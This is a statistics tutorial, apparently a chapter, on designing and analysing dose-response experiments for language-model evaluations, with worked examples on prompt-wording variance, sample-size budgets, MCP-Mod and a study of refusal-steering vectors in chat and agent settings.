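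### Sequential designs

In a sequential design, early results determine the later doses. The simplest version runs a coarse grid and then refines it. Take the peaked curve from the section on two levels, with doses from 0 to 2, and ignore sampling error for the moment:

1. The experimenter runs doses 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and gets rates of 10%, 70%, 40%, 21% and 14%.
2. The highest rate is at 0.5. If the curve has a single peak, the peak lies between the neighbouring doses, 0 and 1.
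3. The experimenter runs 0.25, 0.375 and 0.75, and gets 70%, 74% and 55%. The peak must now lie between 0.25 and 0.5.
4. The experimenter stops, because finer steps would no longer change any decision.

Dose-response curves are nearly flat at the top, so locating the peak more precisely would take many more answers. Reliably telling a rate of 70% from one of 74% takes more than 2,000 answers at each dose. It is usually enough to report a range, for example that every dose from 0.25 to 0.5 gives a rate of at least 70%.

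An experimenter can use an up-and-down rule to find the dose at which a rate reaches 50%. Statisticians developed the rule in the 1940s, and psychologists still use it to measure the faintest sound a person can hear. Suppose a model refuses more requests as a steering dose rises. After each request, the experimenter raises the dose one step if the model complied and lowers it one step if the model refused. In the simulation below, the true refusal rates at doses 2 to 6 are 3%, 11%, 35%, 71% and 92%, and successive pairs of digits of π serve as the random numbers.

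| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Refused | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The first three runs mostly reflect the starting dose. The other eleven doses average 4.5, close to the true midpoint of about 4.4. Another sequence of the same length could easily miss the midpoint by half a step or more.

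A small change to the rule lets the experimenter target other refusal rates. If the experimenter lowers the dose after every refusal but raises it only after k compliant answers in a row, the dose settles near the level where the refusal rate p satisfies (1 − p)^k = ½. This rate is 29% for k = 2 and about 5% for k = 13.

The up-and-down rule spends nearly all of its runs near one point, so it gives little information about plateaus, and it can fail badly on a curve that turns down. Beyond the peak, the rule raises the dose after each compliant answer, which makes refusals even rarer, so the dose keeps climbing. The rule also works one run at a time. For short prompts, where software can send thousands of requests at once, a coarse grid is faster and gives more information. The up-and-down rule makes more sense when every run is a long, expensive agent task.

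### Wording as a source of variation

"Keep text between tool calls under 50 words" and "Never write more than 50 words before your next tool call" set the same limit, but the model may do better with one than with the other. A claim about word limits in general covers every reasonable way of stating one, and the experiment uses only a sample of those wordings.

Suppose the success rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of σ_w, and between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of σ_r. With J wordings and n runs of each, the overall average has a standard error of

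SE = √( σ_w²/J + σ_r²/(J·n) )

More runs shrink only the second term. If σ_w is 6 points and there are 8 wordings, the first term alone gives 6/√8 = 2.1 points, however many runs each wording gets. For a rate near 50%, σ_r is 50 points, and the totals are:

| Wordings | Runs per wording | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 6.5 points |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 3.3 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.7 points |
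| 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2.1 points |

Forty wordings with 10 runs each are nearly as precise as 8 wordings with a hundred times as many runs. With a single wording, the results don't show the 6-point variation between wordings, so a standard error calculated from the runs would be 2.5 points instead of 6.5. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, similarly separates randomness in the model's responses from sensitivity to the prompt.

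*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of evidence on this kind of variation, with more than 250 million outputs from small open models answering multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared in over 6,500 versions, which combined 13 phrasings of the instruction with different answer labels, separators and answer orders, and with or without worked examples. For Mistral-7B, accuracy averaged over everything else differed by 8 points between the best and worst phrasings. Thirteen draws from a normal distribution typically span about 3.3 standard deviations, so that range suggests a σ_w of around 2.4 points. The σ_w within a single format could be larger, because averaging can cancel out the effects of phrasings that help in one format and hurt in another.

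OLMo, another of the models, scored from 1% to 99% on a test of common sense, depending on the version. The order of the answers probably mattered more than the phrasing. One order always put the correct option first, and a model that tends to pick the same position would score very high or very low on versions that used it. Worked examples narrowed the spread in accuracy but didn't eliminate it. Habba and colleagues also found that in 35 of 57 subject areas, Mistral scored more than one standard deviation higher with the original prompts than with the average version. A benchmark's standard prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how a model does with typical prompts.

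Survey research shows the same problem with opinions instead of accuracy. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026), Crainic, Yee and Koh asked six models to answer three questions from a US election survey in the role of voters. They listed the defensible choices of model, persona, framing, system prompt tone, temperature and number of examples, which gave a grid of 2,592 combinations, and tested 600 specifications. This approach, called specification curve analysis, reports results for a range of reasonable set-ups instead of one.

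On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variance in answers and the choice of model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases on the three questions. But on the better-posed questions, the gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as among real voters, and averaging over more prompts can't remove this error because most prompts share it.

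Small models may be especially sensitive to incidental features of the prompt. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave psychological questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and found that these features often caused more variation than the meaning of the questions did.

### The same wordings at every level

The experimenter should write each wording as a template with a gap for the number, and use every template at every level. If some wordings are simply better than others by a constant amount, that amount then cancels out of the comparison between levels. Write w for a wording's constant advantage and g(d) for any further advantage that depends on the dose. The difference between two levels for that wording is

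[μ(1) + w + g(1)] − [μ(0) + w + g(0)] = Δ + g(1) − g(0)

The constant w has gone, but the wording-by-dose interaction, g(1) − g(0), remains. These invented success rates show both cases:

| Wording | Loose limit | Tight limit, no interaction | Tight limit, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 78% | 68% | 60% |

The average drop is 10 points with or without an interaction. Every wording gives that drop when there is no interaction, but with one the drops are 2, 10 and 18 points. Their standard deviation is 8 points, so the average has a standard error of 8/√3 = 4.6 points from the wordings alone, which only more wordings can reduce.

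If each level used different wordings, even wording effects that are constant across levels would add noise to the contrast. When σ_w is 6 points and each level has its own 8 wordings, these effects alone give the contrast a standard error of √2 × 6/√8 = 3 points.

One way to look for an interaction with fewer runs is to vary the wording only at the lowest and highest levels. *Much Ado about Prompting*, which tests how well models classify text using instructions written for human annotators, varies the amount of information in the prompt, then changes the format, framing and wording at the lowest and highest amounts. For a word limit, this design would show whether wording changes the total effect, but it would miss wordings that shift the midpoint of the dose-response curve without changing the response at the lowest or highest level.

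Several people should write the templates independently, and readers who haven't seen the results should confirm that the templates mean the same thing. The test items are also a sample, so they should be drawn at random from the kind of work the claim is about. Each item should be tested at every level.

### Sample sizes

If every wording runs with every item at every level, the standard error of the contrast between two levels is approximately

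SE = √( τ_w²/J + τ_i²/I + 2σ²/(J·I·K) )

J, I and K are the numbers of wordings, items and repeats. τ_w and τ_i are the standard deviations of the *effect* across wordings and across items, and σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same item with the same prompt. The standard error has to be at most the size of the effect divided by 2.8 to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level.

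The pilot supplies the inputs. Its measured effects vary across wordings partly because of run-to-run noise, so the experimenter has to subtract the noise variance. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 7 points and noise accounts for 5.7, then τ_w is about √(7² − 5.7²) = 4 points. An estimate from a handful of wordings is rough, so the experimenter should repeat the calculation with a larger τ_w. Using few wordings also widens the final interval. If wording is the main source of error, a 95% interval from 8 wordings extends 2.36 standard errors each way rather than 1.96.

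### Registration and fresh data

The registered plan lists the levels, wordings, items and repeats, the main quantity and how to calculate it, the rule for unusable answers, and when data collection will stop. Without one, an experimenter can try several reasonable analyses and report the most striking, perhaps without intending to mislead.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, show how much such choices can affect results. They compared three open models on five tests of truthfulness, bias and similar traits, while varying the prompt template, the number of examples, the randomness of the output and the scoring method. On a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, each of the six possible rankings appeared under at least one combination of settings. They had fixed the settings and the main measure in advance with a dated entry in a code repository. They also list the decisions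 they made after seeing the results, including which comparisons to highlight.

A plan should also name the evaluation software and its version. Li and colleagues ran one model through three standard packages with nominally the same settings, and its scores on a truthfulness test differed by up to 21.7 points. Each package scored the answers differently.

The main estimates should come from new runs, because the pilot results informed the choice of levels. Those runs should be in random order. If all the runs with loose limits happen on Monday and all those with tight limits on Friday, a change to the model's servers on Wednesday will look like an effect of the limit.

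### A complete budget

Suppose the pilot for the word-limit experiment found that success falls somewhere between 200 and 12 words. The plan could be:

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Levels | Limits of 10,000 (never binding), 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12 words |
| Wordings | 8 templates, each used at every level |
| Items | 100 programming tasks, each run with every template |
| Repeats | 2 |
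| Main runs | 6 × 8 × 100 × 2 = 9,600 |
| Instruction deleted | 100 tasks × 4 repeats = 400 |
| Total | 10,000 runs |

Assume that the effect of a limit varies with a standard deviation of 4 points across wordings and 15 points across tasks, and that repeated runs of one task have a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error of the contrast between any limit and the loosest one is then

√( 4²/8 + 15²/100 + 2 × 35²/1,600 ) = √(2.0 + 2.25 + 1.53) = 2.4 points

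This design would reliably detect a drop of about 7 points but would probably miss a drop of 3 points. Reliably detecting a 3-point drop requires a standard error of 1.1. With only 8 wordings, the variation between them alone contributes 1.4, so no number of extra tasks or repeats would be enough.

The standard error of the midpoint is roughly the standard error of one level divided by the slope of the curve at the midpoint. If success falls from 70% to 50% along a Hill curve with h = 2, it drops by about 7 points per halving of the limit near the midpoint. A standard error of 2.4 points is then about a third of a halving, so the 95% interval for a midpoint of 50 words would run from roughly 30 to 80. Uncertainty about the plateaus would widen that interval, and fitting several levels together would narrow it.

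If 10,000 runs are too many, the repeats should go first:

| Change | Main runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,600 | 2.4 points |
| 1 repeat instead of 2 | 4,800 | 2.7 points |
| 50 tasks instead of 100 | 4,800 | 3.1 points |
| 4 wordings instead of 8 | 4,800 | 3.1 points |

After cutting repeats, the experimenter should drop the 200-word level if the curve was flat there in the pilot, and then some of the tasks. Wordings should go last, because four are barely enough to estimate how much wording matters.

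The experimenter could also use the second repeat to test a second edit. The original Claude Code line also capped final responses at 100 words. Running every combination of limit, wording and task once with that cap and once without it still takes 9,600 runs. Each limit keeps its 1,600 runs, so its effect averaged over the two versions is about as precise as before. The experimenter can also compare the response curves with and without the cap to see whether the cap makes a tight limit more harmful. If this interaction between the cap and the limit varies across wordings and tasks as much as the limit's own effect does, its standard error at any one limit would be about 3.2 points, so the experiment would reliably detect an interaction of about 9 points.

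## Fitting, comparing and reporting the curve

The word-limit experiment planned in the previous section would produce six success rates, with 1,600 runs behind each. Suppose these are the results:

| Limit in words | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 70% | 69% | 66% | 60% | 54% | 51% |

The experimenter wants to know how tight the limit can be before success drops by 5 points. No tested limit gave exactly that drop, so the experimenter has to estimate the answer from a fitted curve.

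### From averages to a curve

Before fitting a curve, the experimenter should plot every level with its interval. At the planned precision, each drop from the loosest limit is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the 10-point drop at 50 words is clear, but the 4-point drop at 100 words could be due to chance.

Side effects belong on the same horizontal axis. For a word limit, these could include the share of runs in which the model failed to mention an error it had found. For steering, they usually include text quality. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, scored fluency at 11 steering strengths and reported results only up to the highest at which average fluency stayed above a cut-off. In that range, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Large shifts towards other tokens appeared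 only at strengths where fluency had deteriorated. An experimenter who tested only those strengths might have concluded that steering readily introduces words that don't fit the context.

The next step is to fit a curve that assumes no formula, such as straight segments between neighbouring averages. On a logarithmic axis, the segment from 100 to 50 words reaches 65% at a limit of 89 words. A Hill curve with plateaus at 70% and 50%, a midpoint at 50 words and h = 2 passes within a quarter of a percentage point of all six averages and reaches 65% at 87 words. The two answers nearly agree, so the choice of formula matters little here. If they had been far apart, the Hill curve's answer would have come from its formula rather than from the data.

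To find the uncertainty of the 87 words, the experimenter can use a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the experiment, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each drawn task, at every limit.
3. Recalculate the six averages, refit the curve and record where it reaches a 5-point drop.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the answers.

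Resampling single runs instead of whole tasks would make the interval too narrow. Suppose a model always completes half of 100 tasks and never completes the other half, and each task runs ten times. Resampling the 1,000 runs treats them as 1,000 different tasks and gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while resampling tasks gives the correct 5 points. The wordings are also a sample, so step 1 should draw from the eight templates too. With the precision planned earlier, the interval for the 5-point drop would run from roughly 45 to 160 words.

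Some resamples will give averages from which no midpoint can be estimated. Discarding them without reporting it makes the result look more certain than it is. In one analysis, Pinto rejected a setting because 12% of its resamples gave no midpoint, exceeding the 10% limit set beforehand.

The last check is to leave out one level, refit, and predict the rate at that level. The choice of level matters because predicting a middle level tests whether a formula can interpolate, but gives little evidence about how it behaves beyond the range. Without the 50-word level, a straight line through the four neighbouring limits predicts 60% there, as does the Hill curve, so this test can't distinguish them. But the same line predicts 96% for a limit of 10,000 words, where the measured rate is 70%.

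### MCP-Mod

An experimenter who keeps trying formulas will usually find one that fits. Drug developers face the same problem when they choose a dose for large trials. One of their solutions is MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modelling), which Bretz, Pinheiro and Branson introduced in 2005. The European Medicines Agency accepted the method in its *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014).

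The procedure starts before the data exist, with a short list of plausible shapes. Each shape gets its own contrast, a weighted sum of the averages whose weights add up to zero. Bornkamp, Pinheiro and Bretz (2009), in *MCPMod*, give the weights that are most likely to detect a given shape:

cᵢ ∝ nᵢ(mᵢ − m̄)

Here nᵢ is the number of observations at dose i, mᵢ is the response that the shape predicts there, and m̄ is the average prediction over all observations. The test statistic divides the weighted sum of the measured averages by its standard error:

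T = Σcᵢȳᵢ / ( S·√(Σcᵢ²/nᵢ) )

S is the standard deviation of single outcomes within a dose. If the largest T exceeds a threshold adjusted for the number of shapes tested, there is a dose signal. The experimenter then fits only the shapes that passed, with their parameters free, and either chooses one or averages them. To average them, the experimenter can weight each model in proportion to e^(−AIC/2).

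Take the rates used earlier to illustrate a reversal, 20%, 45%, 70% and 55% at doses 0 to 3, but with only 20 answers at each dose:

| Shape | Assumed pattern at doses 0 to 3 | T | Weight | Fitted rate at dose 3 | Predicted rate at dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.7 | 23% | 67% | 80% |
| Saturating | 0, 0.67, 0.80, 0.86 | 3.1 | 27% | 62% | 65% |
| Peak at dose 2 | 0, 0.75, 1, 0.75 | 3.3 | 50% | 57% | 30% |

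With three shapes the threshold is at most 2.2, so all three pass. A significant contrast therefore shows that the outcome depends on the dose, but doesn't confirm the shape behind the contrast. The weights favour the peak only mildly, but with 200 answers per dose and the same rates, the peak would get more than 99%. EMA says more generally that a sample large enough to detect a dose response is usually unsuitable for estimating one.

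Averaging doesn't help beyond the tested range. At dose 4 the weighted average is 51%, but the individual models' predictions range from 30% to 80%. The companies that applied to EMA advise against extrapolating with the same method.

Much of this applies to model evaluation. EMA's opinion requires at least three distinct doses for the test and four for the modelling, counting dose zero. The applicants' rule of thumb is four to seven doses above zero across more than a tenfold range, with three to seven candidate shapes. The dose must also be a quantity with meaningful differences between its values, which excludes a series of increasingly forceful wordings. EMA notes that picking a dose because it beat the control impressively will, on average, overstate its effect. This is regression to the mean again, and it also affects anyone who tries ten steering coefficients and reports the best.

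Two things need changing. The formula for T assumes a separate group of patients at each dose, whereas an ablation experiment usually runs the same items at every level. The experimenter can instead calculate Σcᵢyᵢ for each item, then divide the average by its standard error across items. The candidate list should also include a curve that turns down, because steering so often damages the output at high doses. (For anyone using the software, CRAN's *MCPMod* page directs users to a newer R package, DoseFinding.)

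### Steering in chat and in an agent

Pinto's comparison of steering in chat and in an agent setting shows what a full set of doses can change. It is a preprint by an independent researcher, and Pinto discloses that an autonomous AI research loop wrote the plans, ran the experiments and scored the results. Pinto chose the questions and decided what to claim.

The first version, *Present but Rescaled*, appeared in July 2026. It divided the effect of a refusal vector in the agent setting by its effect in chat. The ratio was 2.00 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B, which suggested that agent use amplifies steering in some models and weakens it in others. But the doses used for such ratios were close together, just below the point where the effect levelled off.

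The revised version covers eight cases in six models. Each case is one model with a vector that makes it either refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Pinto ran about 200 requests per case, once as plain chat and once in ReAct, a format in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The wording of the request and the vector were the same in both formats. Each setting met Pinto's requirement of at least five doses around the midpoint, and Pinto fitted a four-parameter S-shaped curve to each.

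The ratio depended on the dose. In all five cases where Pinto could score it, it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others, so the same case could be classed as an amplifier or an attenuator. Some of this variation is expected, because once both curves reach similar plateaus the ratio is close to 1, and a small difference or chance can put it on either side. The ratio also does not reliably show which way the curve moved. Among 80 pairs of ratios from cases whose curves had moved in opposite directions, nine had overlapping intervals.

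Pinto therefore replaced the ratio with the difference between midpoints:

shift = midpoint in the agent setting − midpoint in chat

For Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was +1.01 (95% interval 0.78 to 1.27), so the agent setting needed a higher coefficient for the same share of refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, with a vector that also induces refusals, the shift was −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9), so the agent setting needed a lower coefficient. Pinto excluded two of the eight cases from the conclusions. Of the other six, four had clearly negative shifts, Llama-3.1-8B had a positive shift, and Qwen2.5-3B had an interval that included zero.

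We can't conclude that Qwen's curve moved twelve times as far as Llama's, because a unit of the coefficient means something different in each model. Taking the ratio of the two midpoints within each model avoids this problem. For Llama the ratio is about 1.21, so the agent setting needed a dose about 21% higher to reach its midpoint.

Pinto also checked whether the same coefficient moved the activations equally far in both settings. In Llama, each unit moved them 19% further in the agent setting than in chat. This makes the result more surprising, since a larger effect per unit should have lowered the midpoint in the agent setting. Correcting for this difference raises Llama's shift from 1.01 to 2.14.

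One remaining confound is that only the chat prompt contained an instruction encouraging the model to comply. The shift therefore combines the effects of switching to the agent format and removing that instruction. Earlier data suggested that the instruction had little effect, but they came from one dose in one model family.

### Fits and forecasts that failed

The estimated size of a shift depends on the formula: Pinto's estimates varied by up to a factor of three across five formulas, though their signs stayed the same. The bootstrap intervals don't include this variation, because every resample uses the same formula. The interval of 0.78 to 1.27 for Llama is therefore for the midpoint shift of one particular S-shaped curve. Pinto's tests also reject the idea that the agent curve is just the chat curve moved sideways, so the shift at the 25% or 75% point would differ from the shift at the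 midpoint.

Llama's result also depends on which doses are included. Pinto's main fit used every dose, including those so high that the steering vector no longer separated the two settings better than random directions did. Two of Pinto's registered plans called for leaving such doses out. Without them, Llama's shift is +1.35 with an interval from −0.03 to 1.59, which just includes zero. Since Llama is the only clear positive case, the claim that shifts go in both directions is less secure than the claim that they are often negative.

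Pinto also tried to predict the shifts from how sensitive a model's next-token probabilities were to the vector, measured before the model generated any text. The prediction ranked the first four models perfectly, and still did when a fifth was added. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered a forecast that its shift would be positive and, relative to the length of its activations, the largest of the six. The measured shift was −886 (−945 to −806), and Pinto reports the forecast as refuted. Gemma's coefficients are on a much larger scale; relative to activation length, its shift was −0.22, compared with +0.08 for Llama. The earlier perfect ranking of four models was weak evidence because it would occur by chance one time in 24, and because Pinto had pursued this measure after seeing that it ranked those models well.

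The most instructive failure is OLMo-2-7B with a vector that makes it refuse harmless requests, the case described earlier in which the response collapsed. The S-shaped fit gave a shift in the opposite direction from the measured responses. Only 25% of 56 alternative analyses agreed on the sign of the shift, compared with at least 93% in every other case. Pinto excluded the case, although its fitted shift of +20.4 was the largest positive one in the study and would have supported the claim that shifts occur in both directions.

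Part of the cause was how the analysis treated incoherent answers. At a coefficient of 43, none of the 200 chat answers was coherent, so the chat curve had no point at that dose. The agent curve kept its point because two agent answers were coherent. Those two answers had the same outcome, which gave no usable estimate of uncertainty, so the software substituted the smallest value it allowed. The fit then gave one of the least reliable points as much weight as the most reliable ones.

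### Answers lost at high doses

Dropping incoherent or unparseable answers changes which items the average describes. Suppose a model refuses 10% of short requests and 50% of long ones. With equal numbers of each, the average refusal rate is 30%. Now suppose a strong dose leaves the model's tendency to refuse unchanged but turns every answer to a long request into gibberish. If the experimenter drops those answers, the refusal rate falls to 10%, and the vector seems to have prevented refusals.

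Running the same items at every level doesn't solve this problem, because the items that remain can differ between levels. The problem can also affect cases that look fine. In the six cases Pinto kept, some averages were based on as few as 26 answers.

One remedy is a joint outcome, which counts an answer only if it is both coherent and a refusal, and divides by all the items. Pinto's outcome had this name, "refused and coherent", but the analysis dropped incoherent answers before averaging, so they left the denominator as well. For OLMo in the agent setting, the published figures imply roughly the following:

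| | Coefficient 30 | Coefficient 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 23% | 1% |
| Refusals among coherent answers | 100% | 0% |
| Coherent refusals among all answers | 23% | 0% |
| Bounds if each lost answer could be a refusal or not | 23–100% | 0–99% |

The second row suggests that the vector switches from working perfectly to not working at all. The third row shows that at 30 the vector had already stopped producing usable refusals in most cases. The bounds show that the coherent answers alone barely constrain the refusal rate at 43.

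Bounds make more sense when an answer exists but the software failed to read it, as may have happened with some questionnaires in the gratitude experiment. Gibberish has no underlying answer to recover, so the joint outcome describes it better. But a joint rate can fall because the model refuses less or because it produces more gibberish, so the share of coherent answers should appear next to it at every dose.

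### When the curve has not levelled off

If the outcome is still changing at the highest dose, the plateau is unknown, and so is the midpoint. Suppose the refusal rate is 10% at dose 0, about 15% at dose 1 and 26% at dose 2. A Hill curve with h = 2 fits these results to within one percentage point whether it has a plateau at 90% and a midpoint at dose 4, or a plateau at 50% and a midpoint at dose 2.4. Software will often print a midpoint anyway, sometimes far beyond the last tested dose.

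The experimenter can report three things instead:

- The outcome at the highest dose, with the size of the last step, so that readers can see the curve was still rising.
- The dose at which the outcome reaches a fixed value within the range, such as a refusal rate of 20%.
- The dose that gives half of the largest effect within the tested range. Bornkamp and colleagues define their target doses this way, which avoids the need for a plateau.

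In the example, the largest observed effect is 16 points, and the first curve reaches half of that at about dose 1.3. If the true curve never falls, its midpoint can't be lower than this, because a higher plateau would only move the midpoint up. Apart from sampling error, we can then report that the midpoint is at least 1.3, but not that it is 4.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Evidence | Strongest justified wording |
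|---|---|
| One line removed, two levels | "Removing this line changed the score by x points in this setting." |
| Several lines removed together | "Removing these lines together changed the score by x points." |
| Two levels, with a narrow interval around zero | "The difference between these two levels is smaller than x." |
| Two levels, with many wordings and items | "Removing instructions of this kind changed the score by x points on average, across the wordings and tasks sampled." |
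| Several levels and a clear trend | "The score tended to rise with the dose between a and b." |
| Narrow intervals for every step | "No step between tested levels lowered the score by more than x points." |
| A clear rise followed by a clear fall | "The score rose and then fell, with its highest measured value at dose a." |
| Many answers lost at one dose | "At dose a, x% of all answers were coherent refusals and y% were incoherent." |
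| No plateau within the range | "The effect was still growing at the highest dose, and reached half of its largest observed size at dose a." |
| Two curves whose order holds under every formula tried | "The agent setting needed a higher dose than chat for the same effect." |
| At least five levels, both plateaus, and formulas that agree | "The midpoint lies between a and b for this model and these tasks." |
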